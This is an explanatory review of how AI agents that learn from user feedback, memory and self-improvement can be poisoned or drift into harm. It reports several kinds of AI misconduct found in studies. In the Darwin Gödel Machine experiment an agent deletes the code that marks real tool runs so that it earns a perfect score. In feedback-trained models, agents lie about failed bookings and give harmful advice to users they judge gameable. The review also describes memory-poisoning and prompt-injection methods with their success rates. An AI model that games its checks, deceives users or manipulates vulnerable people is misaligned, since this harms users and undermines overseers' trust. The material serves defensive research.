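An attacker who could write the training answers directly reached 97% on the invented facts, so having to coax the model into writing them weakens the attack considerably but leaves much of its effect. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60% throughout. A developer who checked only for a loss of general ability would therefore have released the poisoned model.

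The false news test covered four headlines, with 60 training runs per headline at each mixture. In the table's two rows for this test, raising the ordinary ratings from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the attacker's share from 33% to 9%, but the attack's gain fell only from 58 percentage points to 41. The ordinary ratings were on other topics and came from data the model had already trained on, so they did little to counter the attack. This setup is realistic for a subject that only the attacker asks about. On a popular subject, honest users would presumably downvote the false answer.

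On the code questions, a model with no preference would score 50%, so 53% means that the attack turned a strong preference for safe code into roughly none. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred ratings are enough to shift behaviour, but the code test used 2,000. They also tested only one small model and one training method, and note that companies may already filter out such feedback. The experiments show that one person with a rating button can plant a specific falsehood for everybody if the developer trains on hundreds of that person's ratings. They don't show how many ratings an attacker would need among the millions that a large company might collect.

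Users could still influence training if the rating button were removed, because companies can also reuse their customers' prompts in training and let a reward model score the answers. In 2024 Bocheng Chen, Hanqing Guo and colleagues studied attackers who supply only such prompts. When crafted prompts made up 1% of the data, answers to prompts containing a chosen trigger word became up to twice as toxic. These attackers violate the assumption that nobody steers the data, because they choose some of the prompts the model trains on.

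### When users approve of what harms them

Honest users can still teach the wrong lesson if they can't see what the agent did. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. The study followed 127 such learners for two weeks to a year. In one arrangement the judge was a separate, frozen model, so the learner could not change its own standard of judgement. This judge read the user's reaction without seeing the result.

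In a simulated shop, where users knew whether they had received the right product, one version of this judge counted polite resignation as success. Three of five learners collapsed after training on these mistaken judgments on the first night. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five learners trained with it performed close to one trained on true outcomes, but their performance then declined because clear verdicts were scarce.

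The result was worse in a customer-service simulation, where customers saw only the conversation and not the company's database. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting the reactions better could not have helped, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the learner's final performance. The models are tiny and the users simulated, but it is easy to imagine a real customer thanking an agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

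An agent can also learn to influence users so that they approve. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of their test situations. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models. The researchers then used KTO to train it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and used the updated model in the next round.

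"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" trains a language model on feedback from simulated users in four settings. In the first, users describe a destructive urge and like to hear it encouraged. In the second, they want a booking and can't see that the booking tool has failed. In the third, they ask whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they want agreement with their politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad answers in this way, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became steadily more extreme. The model told a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work, and claimed to have made restaurant reservations when the booking had failed.

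Because real people vary, Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with users of whom only 2% were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. The model could see a note about each user's history and character. It learned to give harmful advice to the gameable users and sound advice to everyone else. In one demonstration, a man asked for help with his temper. When the note described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to look for the causes. When the note described him as gullible, the model told him that his wife should be more submissive and his staff more afraid.

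This is not what the arithmetic of majority votes would suggest. With 2% of users gameable, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.98\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{ordinary user}] + 0.02\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{gameable user}].$$

If the model had to give everyone the same answer, feedback from the 98% would outweigh feedback from the rest. Because it can tell the two groups apart, it can raise the second term without changing the first, however many users are honest. In further tests where half of the users were gameable, the model could also identify them by arbitrary traits, slight differences in their first message, or their reply to its first answer, though a little less reliably in some cases. Paid raters are safer in this one respect because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

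Williams and colleagues found the problem harder to fix than they expected. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. With the filter in place, the booking assistant stopped lying about reservations but learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by telling someone who wanted to attend a festival that subtitles are tiring. The filter missed much of this. In the therapy and politics settings, it detected most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

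Tests before release also did little to reveal the harmful behavior. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. With safety data added in the therapy setting, the toxicity score fell from 0.12 before training to 0.04 afterwards, but the model kept giving harmful advice.

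The researchers instructed the users in these experiments to reward harm, so the results show what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots urging vulnerable people towards serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That fits their findings but doesn't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

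### Tay and GPT-4o

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. On 25 March, Peter Lee, then head of the company's research division, published *Learning from Tay's introduction*, which blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. They had exploited a weakness that Microsoft overlooked, although it had prepared for many kinds of abuse. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because around 40 million people in China were using its similar chatbot, XiaoIce. But XiaoIce's good behaviour with those users turned out to be poor evidence of how Tay would behave on Twitter, especially once some users there had made a game of corrupting it.

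Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weaker example of poisoned learning than its reputation suggests. Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain the vulnerability that users had exploited, and journalists found that many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. A frozen model with the same repeat feature would have posted them too. The episode shows that the assumption of honest feedback can fail within hours of a public release, but it does not show how much Tay had learned.

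OpenAI's case involved no attacker. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hilel and colleagues cite the episode as a reason that training on user feedback has drawn attention.

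Standard evaluations of the new version showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. Such a comparison measures approval, so it could hardly have revealed that optimizing for approval was the problem. Cursor's live comparisons have the same limitation, although programmers have a firmer reason to complain when code fails to run.

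OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the new reward from the other changes in the update, which included how the model used memory and more recent data, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. OpenAI also did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. GPT-4o flattered so many people so openly that the public noticed within days. Screening out dishonest accounts might have reduced Microsoft's problems with Tay, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the users who pressed the thumbs-up button were sincere.

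## Learning through memory and stored skills

Training on user feedback changes a model's weights. An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by writing text in one session and reading it back in another. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two operations:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, including the user's request, the agent's actions and their results. The write operation $U$ turns the record into memory, perhaps by saving all of it, extracting a few facts or merging it with older notes. When a user makes a new request $x_t$, the retrieval operation $\rho$ picks out entries $c_t$ that look relevant, and the software gives them to the model along with the request.

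Many systems measure relevance by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then retrieve the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the request, whether or not the entries are true.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that found four routes into an agent's memory. A user may ask the agent to save something, or the developer's standing instructions may tell it to. The agent may also summarize a long conversation or turn past experience into a reusable procedure. Agents that wrote to memory and retrieved from it more readily were easier to exploit, though those habits also make memory useful.

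### One false claim, from a web page to a booking

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example constructed by the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. A paragraph near the bottom, invisible to people, claims that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider and that assistants should always recommend it. The assistant saves this as a fact about the user's organisation. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

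The October 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues follows a piece of text in this way as it moves from one place to another and gains authority. Forcepoint's example covers the first four rows below, and the last two extend it:

| Where the claim is | What form it takes | What it can now affect |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A sentence from an unknown author | Nothing, until an assistant reads it |
| Current conversation | Text beside the user's request | The answer the assistant is writing |
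| Memory | A saved fact about the organisation | Any later conversation about travel |
| Retrieved context | Background to a request for help | Advice the user has reason to trust |
| Skill | A step in the procedure for rebooking | Every rebooking, without a fresh decision |
| Action | A booking or payment | The user's money and personal details |

The wording barely changes along the way. The largest gain probably comes at the third row, if the assistant saves the claim without its source, because the claim then looks the same as something the user's employer had said. Chen and colleagues describe AuthMemBench, a test that keeps a statement fixed and varies who made it. It shows that summarising can preserve the statement but lose the record of whether it came from the user, an outside observation or a standing instruction. They conclude that a system needs separate permissions for storing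 something and for acting on it.

Prompt injection attacks place instructions in content an AI system reads, for example by hiding them in a web page. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a planted memory may influence a conversation weeks later.

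### What readable memory takes on trust

The case for memory as a safer way to learn is that people can read and correct it, as they can with Anthropic's memory files or the list of saved facts that Microsoft's Copilot shows its users. This case assumes that what the agent records is true and that somebody will inspect it before a false record does much harm.

Inspection is hard to carry out, even though it is easy to offer. If the furniture shop's assistant writes one note after each of 300 chats a day, a month's 9,000 notes take 25 hours to read at ten seconds each. The reader must also be able to tell which notes are false. Someone who doesn't know who the official provider is would see nothing wrong with the note "ABC Travel Support is the official provider."

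Individual users have less reason to check their assistants' notes, though they have fewer of them to check. In a security article on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, Microsoft (2026) advises people to review their assistants' memories and delete suspicious entries. It also acknowledges that users who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it".

### Attackers who can write to the memory

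The early attacks assumed that the attacker could insert records directly. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, tested such an attack on agents for driving, question answering and health records. Their attacker adds a few records, each containing a trigger phrase and a harmful example to follow. An algorithm searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a separate region of the embedding space, where the poisoned records are the nearest neighbours. Requests without the trigger retrieve ordinary records, so the agent handles them normally.

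With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the agents retrieved the malicious examples 82% of the time, and the attack achieved its final effect 63% of the time. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%. The attacker had access to the embedding model's internals when designing the triggers, but the triggers also worked on other embedding models.

This is the most demanding kind of attack, because the trigger has to appear in a later request as well as in the memory. But an attacker may have write access without breaking in, if an outside company hosts the memory or the agent draws on a source that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia.

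### Attackers who only talk to the agent

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without write access to it. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves its past reasoning as examples. The attacker asks normal-looking questions with a misleading remark attached, such as a claim that one patient's data is now under another patient's name. The agent uses the remark in its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then repeats the questions with shorter and shorter remarks, until the memory holds innocent questions paired with wrong reasoning. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these examples and looks up the second patient instead.

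Across shopping, health-record and general question-answering agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time. The agents that Dong and colleagues describe keep records based on user feedback, so the attacker can approve the false ones.

All users share one memory in this set-up. With separate memories, the attacker would need to get into the victim's account. TechRadar reports that a January 2026 paper on health-record agents described these test conditions as idealised. The experiments show that an ordinary user can write false records without special access, but the percentages may not apply to deployed products.

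### Attackers who only publish something

Keeping memories separate helps less if the user brings in the attacker's text. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker hides text in the document to try to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files sent to a particular address.

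An automated search found a reusable form of hidden text, which the researchers placed in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. They measured separately how often models saved the memory and how often a retrieved memory affected later behaviour. The table gives results for models that write their own memories. The last two columns cover later requests related to the planted subject:

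| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Followed the preference or belief once retrieved | Followed the instruction once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
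| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save instructions about actions, but followed them in 60% of cases once they were in its memory. Its protection therefore came mostly from refusing to save them, which would help little against a false memory that arrived by another route.

The attack must succeed at every stage, so its overall success rate is lower than most figures in the table. With a separate program choosing which memories to retrieve, it succeeded in 41–74% of tests on preferences and beliefs and 3–66% of tests on actions, depending on the model. These figures are again for related requests. On unrelated ones, overall success never exceeded 5% because the memory was seldom retrieved, which also makes a dormant memory hard to notice. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a similar attack that stays dormant until an everyday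 request, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting, triggers it.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the attack works on real products but can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

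### Correct cases that teach a bad rule

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Obsessive Experience Poisoning that uses only correct solutions, so an inspector has no false records to find. The attacker, again an ordinary user, submits unusual cases in which an odd method is right. Each case describes a disaster that a different method could cause. When the agent reflects on these cases, it may turn the odd method into a general rule.

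Suppose a shopper reports a lamp with a swollen battery. The shop's assistant should refund the lamp without asking for it back, because posting the battery could start a fire. Normally, asking for a return saves the shop £20. If a fire would cost £100,000, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fire is below one in 5,000. That is surely true of ordinary lamps. But an assistant that has just read ten swollen-battery cases from its memory, all handled correctly, may overestimate the risk and stop asking for any lamp back.

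In the experiments, a simple GPT-4o agent answered 83% of school mathematics problems correctly without memory and 91% after learning from experience with no attack. After the attack it answered only 40% correctly, far fewer than it had without memory. A GPT-5.4 agent that writes its own skills fell from 99% to 29% on mathematics and from 93% to 69% on medical questions. On tasks that used software tools, the attacked agent still got 96% right but took more than twice as many steps, which wastes the operator's money.

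Most of the attack's success came from the imagined disasters. On mathematics, correct solutions alone gave the attack a 15% success rate against GPT-4o, and adding the disasters raised it to 59%. After 50 further harmless requests, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time on tool tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable, because the attack worked about half as often on GPT-4o-mini as on GPT-4o. However, one small model is weak evidence for a general trend, and the GPT-5.4 agent lost less accuracy on medical questions than the GPT-4o agent did.

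The attack was weak when most cases in the batch the agent reflected on were ordinary. One malicious shopper among thousands would therefore struggle to make it work, unless the assistant draws lessons from each shopper separately and then shares them.

An attack can mislead an agent without altering any record. Two of the four attack types in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how memories form, work this way. One changes which experiences the agent keeps from a fixed pool, and the other changes the order in which it combines the same experiences. The model that makes the later decision sees only the finished memory, so it can't check the original experiences for what is missing. Both attacks violate the assumption that nobody steers what the agent learns from.

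Memory can also make an agent unsafe without an attacker. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that legitimate records can become unsafe when an agent keeps them for longer, gives them more authority or applies them more widely than their original conditions justified. In one benchmark they cite, true facts about a user made a harmful request look legitimate. Experience from harmless tasks can also reduce an agent's safety, a problem researchers have studied in self-training agents through experiments on "misevolution". Checking records for false statements would miss such cases because the fault is in how the agent uses the records.

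### Copies that outlive the original

An agent that acts on a bad record may write more bad records. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding one malicious passage to one result from a software tool, then letting the agent carry on with other, harmless tasks from office work, travel, banking and messaging. They used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems that organise text in different ways.

Four of the five systems almost always stored the passage in some form. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the system, and in 9–46% with a passage tailored to each memory system. One system, Graphiti, nearly always stored the passage but returned it only about a third of the time, because its searches return short facts about relationships instead of full records.

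The researchers compared snapshots of the memory to distinguish original records from later copies. With the tailored passage, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one copy. The software didn't write retrieved memories back into storage, but copies could still form because an agent that follows a bad instruction produces a new record of having done so. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make the instruction look like established practice.

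Suppose a false refund rule leads the shop's assistant to grant one improper refund in every five chats, and the assistant saves each refund as an example. After 30 chats, it has saved six examples in addition to the rule. If a manager finds the rule and deletes it, the six examples remain, and they still show the assistant granting improper refunds as if that were normal.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations. The agent then carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system it never did. But the tasks came in sequences averaging 22, and with the worst-affected memory system, 45% of sequences still contained at least one successful attack.

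Skills make the copying problem worse, since a procedure may no longer resemble the experience it came from. *SkillPoison* (2026) compares several attacks on agents' skills, including SkillJack, which hides malicious behaviour in the experiences from which an agent builds its skills. According to Chen and colleagues, removing the original records may not eliminate that behaviour. In another attack they describe, an agent imitates a planted skill, saves the imitation under a new name and uses it in later tasks.

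Their survey of 683 papers finds little evidence on repairing such descendants or on what happens when the agent resumes learning afterwards. They point out that a researcher can demonstrate an attack with one successful path, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place from which the influence could return.

### Attempts seen outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of real attempts involves ordinary businesses. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had written to plant promotional memories. The companies hid many of these behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the companies gave health or financial advice, and one sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy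 to add to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of a business losing its savings and a parent receiving bad advice are hypothetical.

A more hostile campaign appeared in May 2026. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Socket traced it across more than 34 malicious packages in public code libraries. The packages were built to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They also planted altered versions of the files that give coding assistants a project's standing instructions. These files work like memory because the assistant can load them again in later sessions.

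VPNCentral's *TrapDoor Campaign Uses Malicious npm, PyPI, and Crates.io Packages* adds that the attacker hid instructions in invisible zero-width characters, and that the technique may not work consistently across assistants. TrapDoor was a real attack, but it is unclear how many assistants obeyed the hidden instructions. It also undermines the assumption that text memory is readable, because a developer could open one of these files and see nothing wrong while the assistant received extra instructions.

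### Text memory compared with weight updates

Text memory still has advantages over weight updates. A developer can search it, remove a named company from every entry, or require a person to approve any note about payments. Yang and colleagues could trace copies only because they could compare the separate entries that the memory systems stored. Chen and colleagues note that with weight updates, developers have to rely more on records of what each update contained and on tests of the resulting behaviour.

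When another language model filtered inputs and memories for harmful or false content, four older attacks on a mathematics agent succeeded less than 15% of the time, but Obsessive Experience Poisoning still succeeded 40% of the time. This is expected, because the filter looks for bad content and each item in the attack is correct. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that most defensive work concerns injection and comparatively little addresses poisoning.

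Memory is also easier to corrupt. In the experiment with thumbs-up ratings, the attacker needed 200 ratings to plant invented facts in a small model, but a single document can plant a memory. That document usually harms only one user, though, unless many agents share the memory.

Developers can undo weight updates as well as delete memories. They can restore an earlier version of the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the model loses everything it has learned since. Restoring an earlier snapshot of a memory also loses later learning, and it removes copies of a false memory along with the original. Text allows a more selective repair that keeps the legitimate notes, but only if the system has recorded which notes and skills came from which source. Without those records, the developer must either delete what looks suspicious and risk leaving copies behind, or restore a snapshot from before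 the poisoning, which may be hard to identify if the false memory lay dormant for weeks.

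## Agents that train on their own outputs and on AI judges

An agent that saves a note and reads it back a week later is learning from its own output. Some developers go further and let a system write its own training examples, grade them or edit the program that runs it, so that its outputs, judgements or code changes shape its next version. Such a self-improvement loop removes most of the raters and users who might lie, but each design still relies on something unverified.

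### Four designs and what each one trusts

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some human ratings with a list of written principles. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. A model then judges pairs of answers by picking the one that better fits a principle, and the developers train a reward model on these picks as they would on human ratings. People can read the principles, but the method depends on the judging model applying them correctly. Suppose the furniture shop's principle is to treat shoppers fairly, and the judge counts every refused refund as unfair. The assistant will learn to refund everybody, even though the principle looks fine.

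In 2024 researchers at Meta described self-rewarding language models, in which one model both answers prompts and judges its answers. The model first trains on a small set of human-written conversations and graded answers. It then writes several answers to each new prompt, scores them, and trains by direct preference optimisation on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The resulting model repeats the process, judging by the standards it has just learned. Human judgement enters mainly through the seed data, so if that data teaches a wrong standard, later rounds include no outside judgement to correct it.

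*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes Absolute Zero, a system in which a single model alternates between proposing programming problems and solving them. A Python interpreter checks the problems and the solutions. The model earns reward for proposing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly. This setup relies on the interpreter to report results accurately. It is hard to make the interpreter misreport what a program outputs, but it can't check whether a task is worth learning. AgentGen, a related system, draws on a collection of texts to make its invented environments more varied, so the people who wrote those texts have a small influence on what the agent practises.

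The fourth design lets an agent rewrite its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would do so only after proving that a change was beneficial, which is impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each change on programming problems. It starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent then adds a new feature, based on its test logs, to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten problems, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one.

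After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so its improvements were not all specific to SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues state a key assumption of this design, that agents with higher benchmark scores are better at improving themselves. They warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, let them change only their own Python code, and recorded every change. They also kept the underlying language model and the rules for choosing parent agents fixed. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents.

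The researchers did find cheating in a side experiment. The language model sometimes wrote fake output from tools it had never run, and the researchers used the loop to try to reduce this. Their software inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran, and treated the same markers in the model's own text as a sign that it had made up the output. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking functions from them. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see those functions.

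No outsider interfered with this loop, but the assumption that the evaluator is independent of the agent still failed. Later systems leave fewer parts fixed. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists safety evaluation as an unsolved problem when a system and its judge evolve together.

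### Helper models as the weak point

The research organisation FAR AI made a general version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023). The paper points out that most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main system, such as reward models or AI critics that help people judge difficult work. If the main system can exploit its helper, the proposal fails. This can happen without any scheming by the main system, because ordinary training favours whatever the helper scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

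FAR AI rated several families of proposals by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper, and how much incentive it would have. It called the ratings subjective:

| Proposal | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
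| Amplification (copies of an imitating model consult one another, and a new model learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A model has a strong incentive to fool an AI helper when training maximises the helper's output. A model trained to imitate examples gains nothing by fooling anyone, because it only has to match them. An auditing tool gives no training signal, but developers still create some pressure to fool it if they adjust and rerun the training each time a model fails the audit.

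This matters only if helpers are in fact exploitable. FAR AI's best evidence that skill doesn't prevent exploitation came from the board game Go. Go programs ought to be hard to exploit, since they are built to beat opponents. Yet an attacking program, trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the superhuman program KataGo, beat it 97% of the time. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only a little. The attacker still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the 2,000 or so that are enough for strongly superhuman play. The attacker started from random play and was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or after 6% against a version hardened against attack.

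Practising against its target helped the attacker a great deal. It won only about 3% of games against two other strong programs it had never played. A main system in training can also practise against its reward model, which is the comparison FAR AI had in mind, but an auditing tool that the system faces only once would be a harder target. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

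The later experiment in which the agent deleted its markers fits the table's high rating for systems that optimise a score. The rating for imitation now looks too favourable, because work published since 2025 shows that an imitator can pick up a helper's faults without exploiting the helper.

### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the word misevolution for cases in which an agent's self-improvement leads somewhere harmful that nobody intended. They tested four routes of change: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The table gives one measurement for each, and higher figures are safer:

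| Route | Measurement | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers by the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of malicious coding requests by SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to package software containing hidden malicious code, by Qwen3-235B | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
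| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests by AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

To test the effect of self-training on model weights, Shao and colleagues evaluated four Absolute Zero models, all of which became less safe on every benchmark they took. Safety fell modestly on HarmBench, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The decline was much steeper for malicious code: the two coding models refused about a third of requests before self-training, but only 0.6% and 5% afterwards. SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets its own curriculum from its failures, completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of tests before self-training and 55.3% after. The original agent refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to scare viewers, but the trained agent did so. The researchers note that safety can decline even when the self-generated data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

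SE-Agent, which evolved through its memory, ran on a very large coding model and drew up strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate then fell by 45 percentage points, but the rate of successful attacks rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a quarter of cases it neither refused nor carried out the request, so the drop in refusals overstates the harm.

In a second memory experiment, seven leading models received records of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had been rated highly before, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical assistant advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe answer. In a simulated service desk, the agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted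 one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That single rating led it to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. This is the same problem as the furniture shop's, though the collapse was measured on only ten test questions.

The researchers tested tools in two ways. In the first, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and later had the chance to reuse it where that was risky. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In the second, the task was to package software projects containing planted malicious code, and no model refused more than 7.3% of them.

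AFlow searched for the best way to arrange several calls to a model on coding problems, and settled on making three independent attempts and then picking one. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed solution, which explains the workflow result. That is sensible for honest requests, but when the request is to write malware, the most detailed answer is often the most dangerous.

Most of this harm occurred without an attacker. The exceptions are the planted code, the risky archives in the tool-reuse test, and a sales scenario in which the simulated customer was told to reward lies. The researchers wrote the records for the 40 memory cases by hand, so those cases show what effects such memories would have, but not how often they form.

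The researchers tried simple mitigations. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training, told the agent to treat memories as references and not as rules, asked it to assess a project's safety before packaging it, and added a safety reminder to AFlow's selection step. Each mitigation helped, but none restored an agent's original level of safety where there was one to compare with. They also proposed scanning self-written tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again at reuse, but did not test either measure.

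Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether distraction by a longer prompt could explain a result like SE-Agent's. Their agents stored experience only from harmless web and household tasks, and then received harmful requests. On a web test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of these requests without any experience and 51% with it. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories. All seven models tested became less safe, and none recovered as it went on learning.

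Their explanation is that experience teaches an agent how to carry out a task but seldom when to decline one. This doesn't account for every case. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the household test, the memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one in 39% of the cases they examined, mainly by fixing formatting errors. This suggests that the agent had already been attempting the unsafe actions. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

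*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger percentages. It gives a personal assistant a series of ordinary jobs and then tests it on later ones. Agents that had modified their own instructions, memory or skills failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents that had not modified themselves failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests with this pattern, so the gap is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The failure rates across every candidate test that the search tried are a better guide. Self-modifying agents failed 32% of the time and the others 24%, which is still a substantial difference.

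Skills were the most dangerous thing to modify in that study. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked for it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how such faults can persist when an agent completes a task unsafely and saves the method as a skill. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether a loop can stay safe without any human input.

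### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

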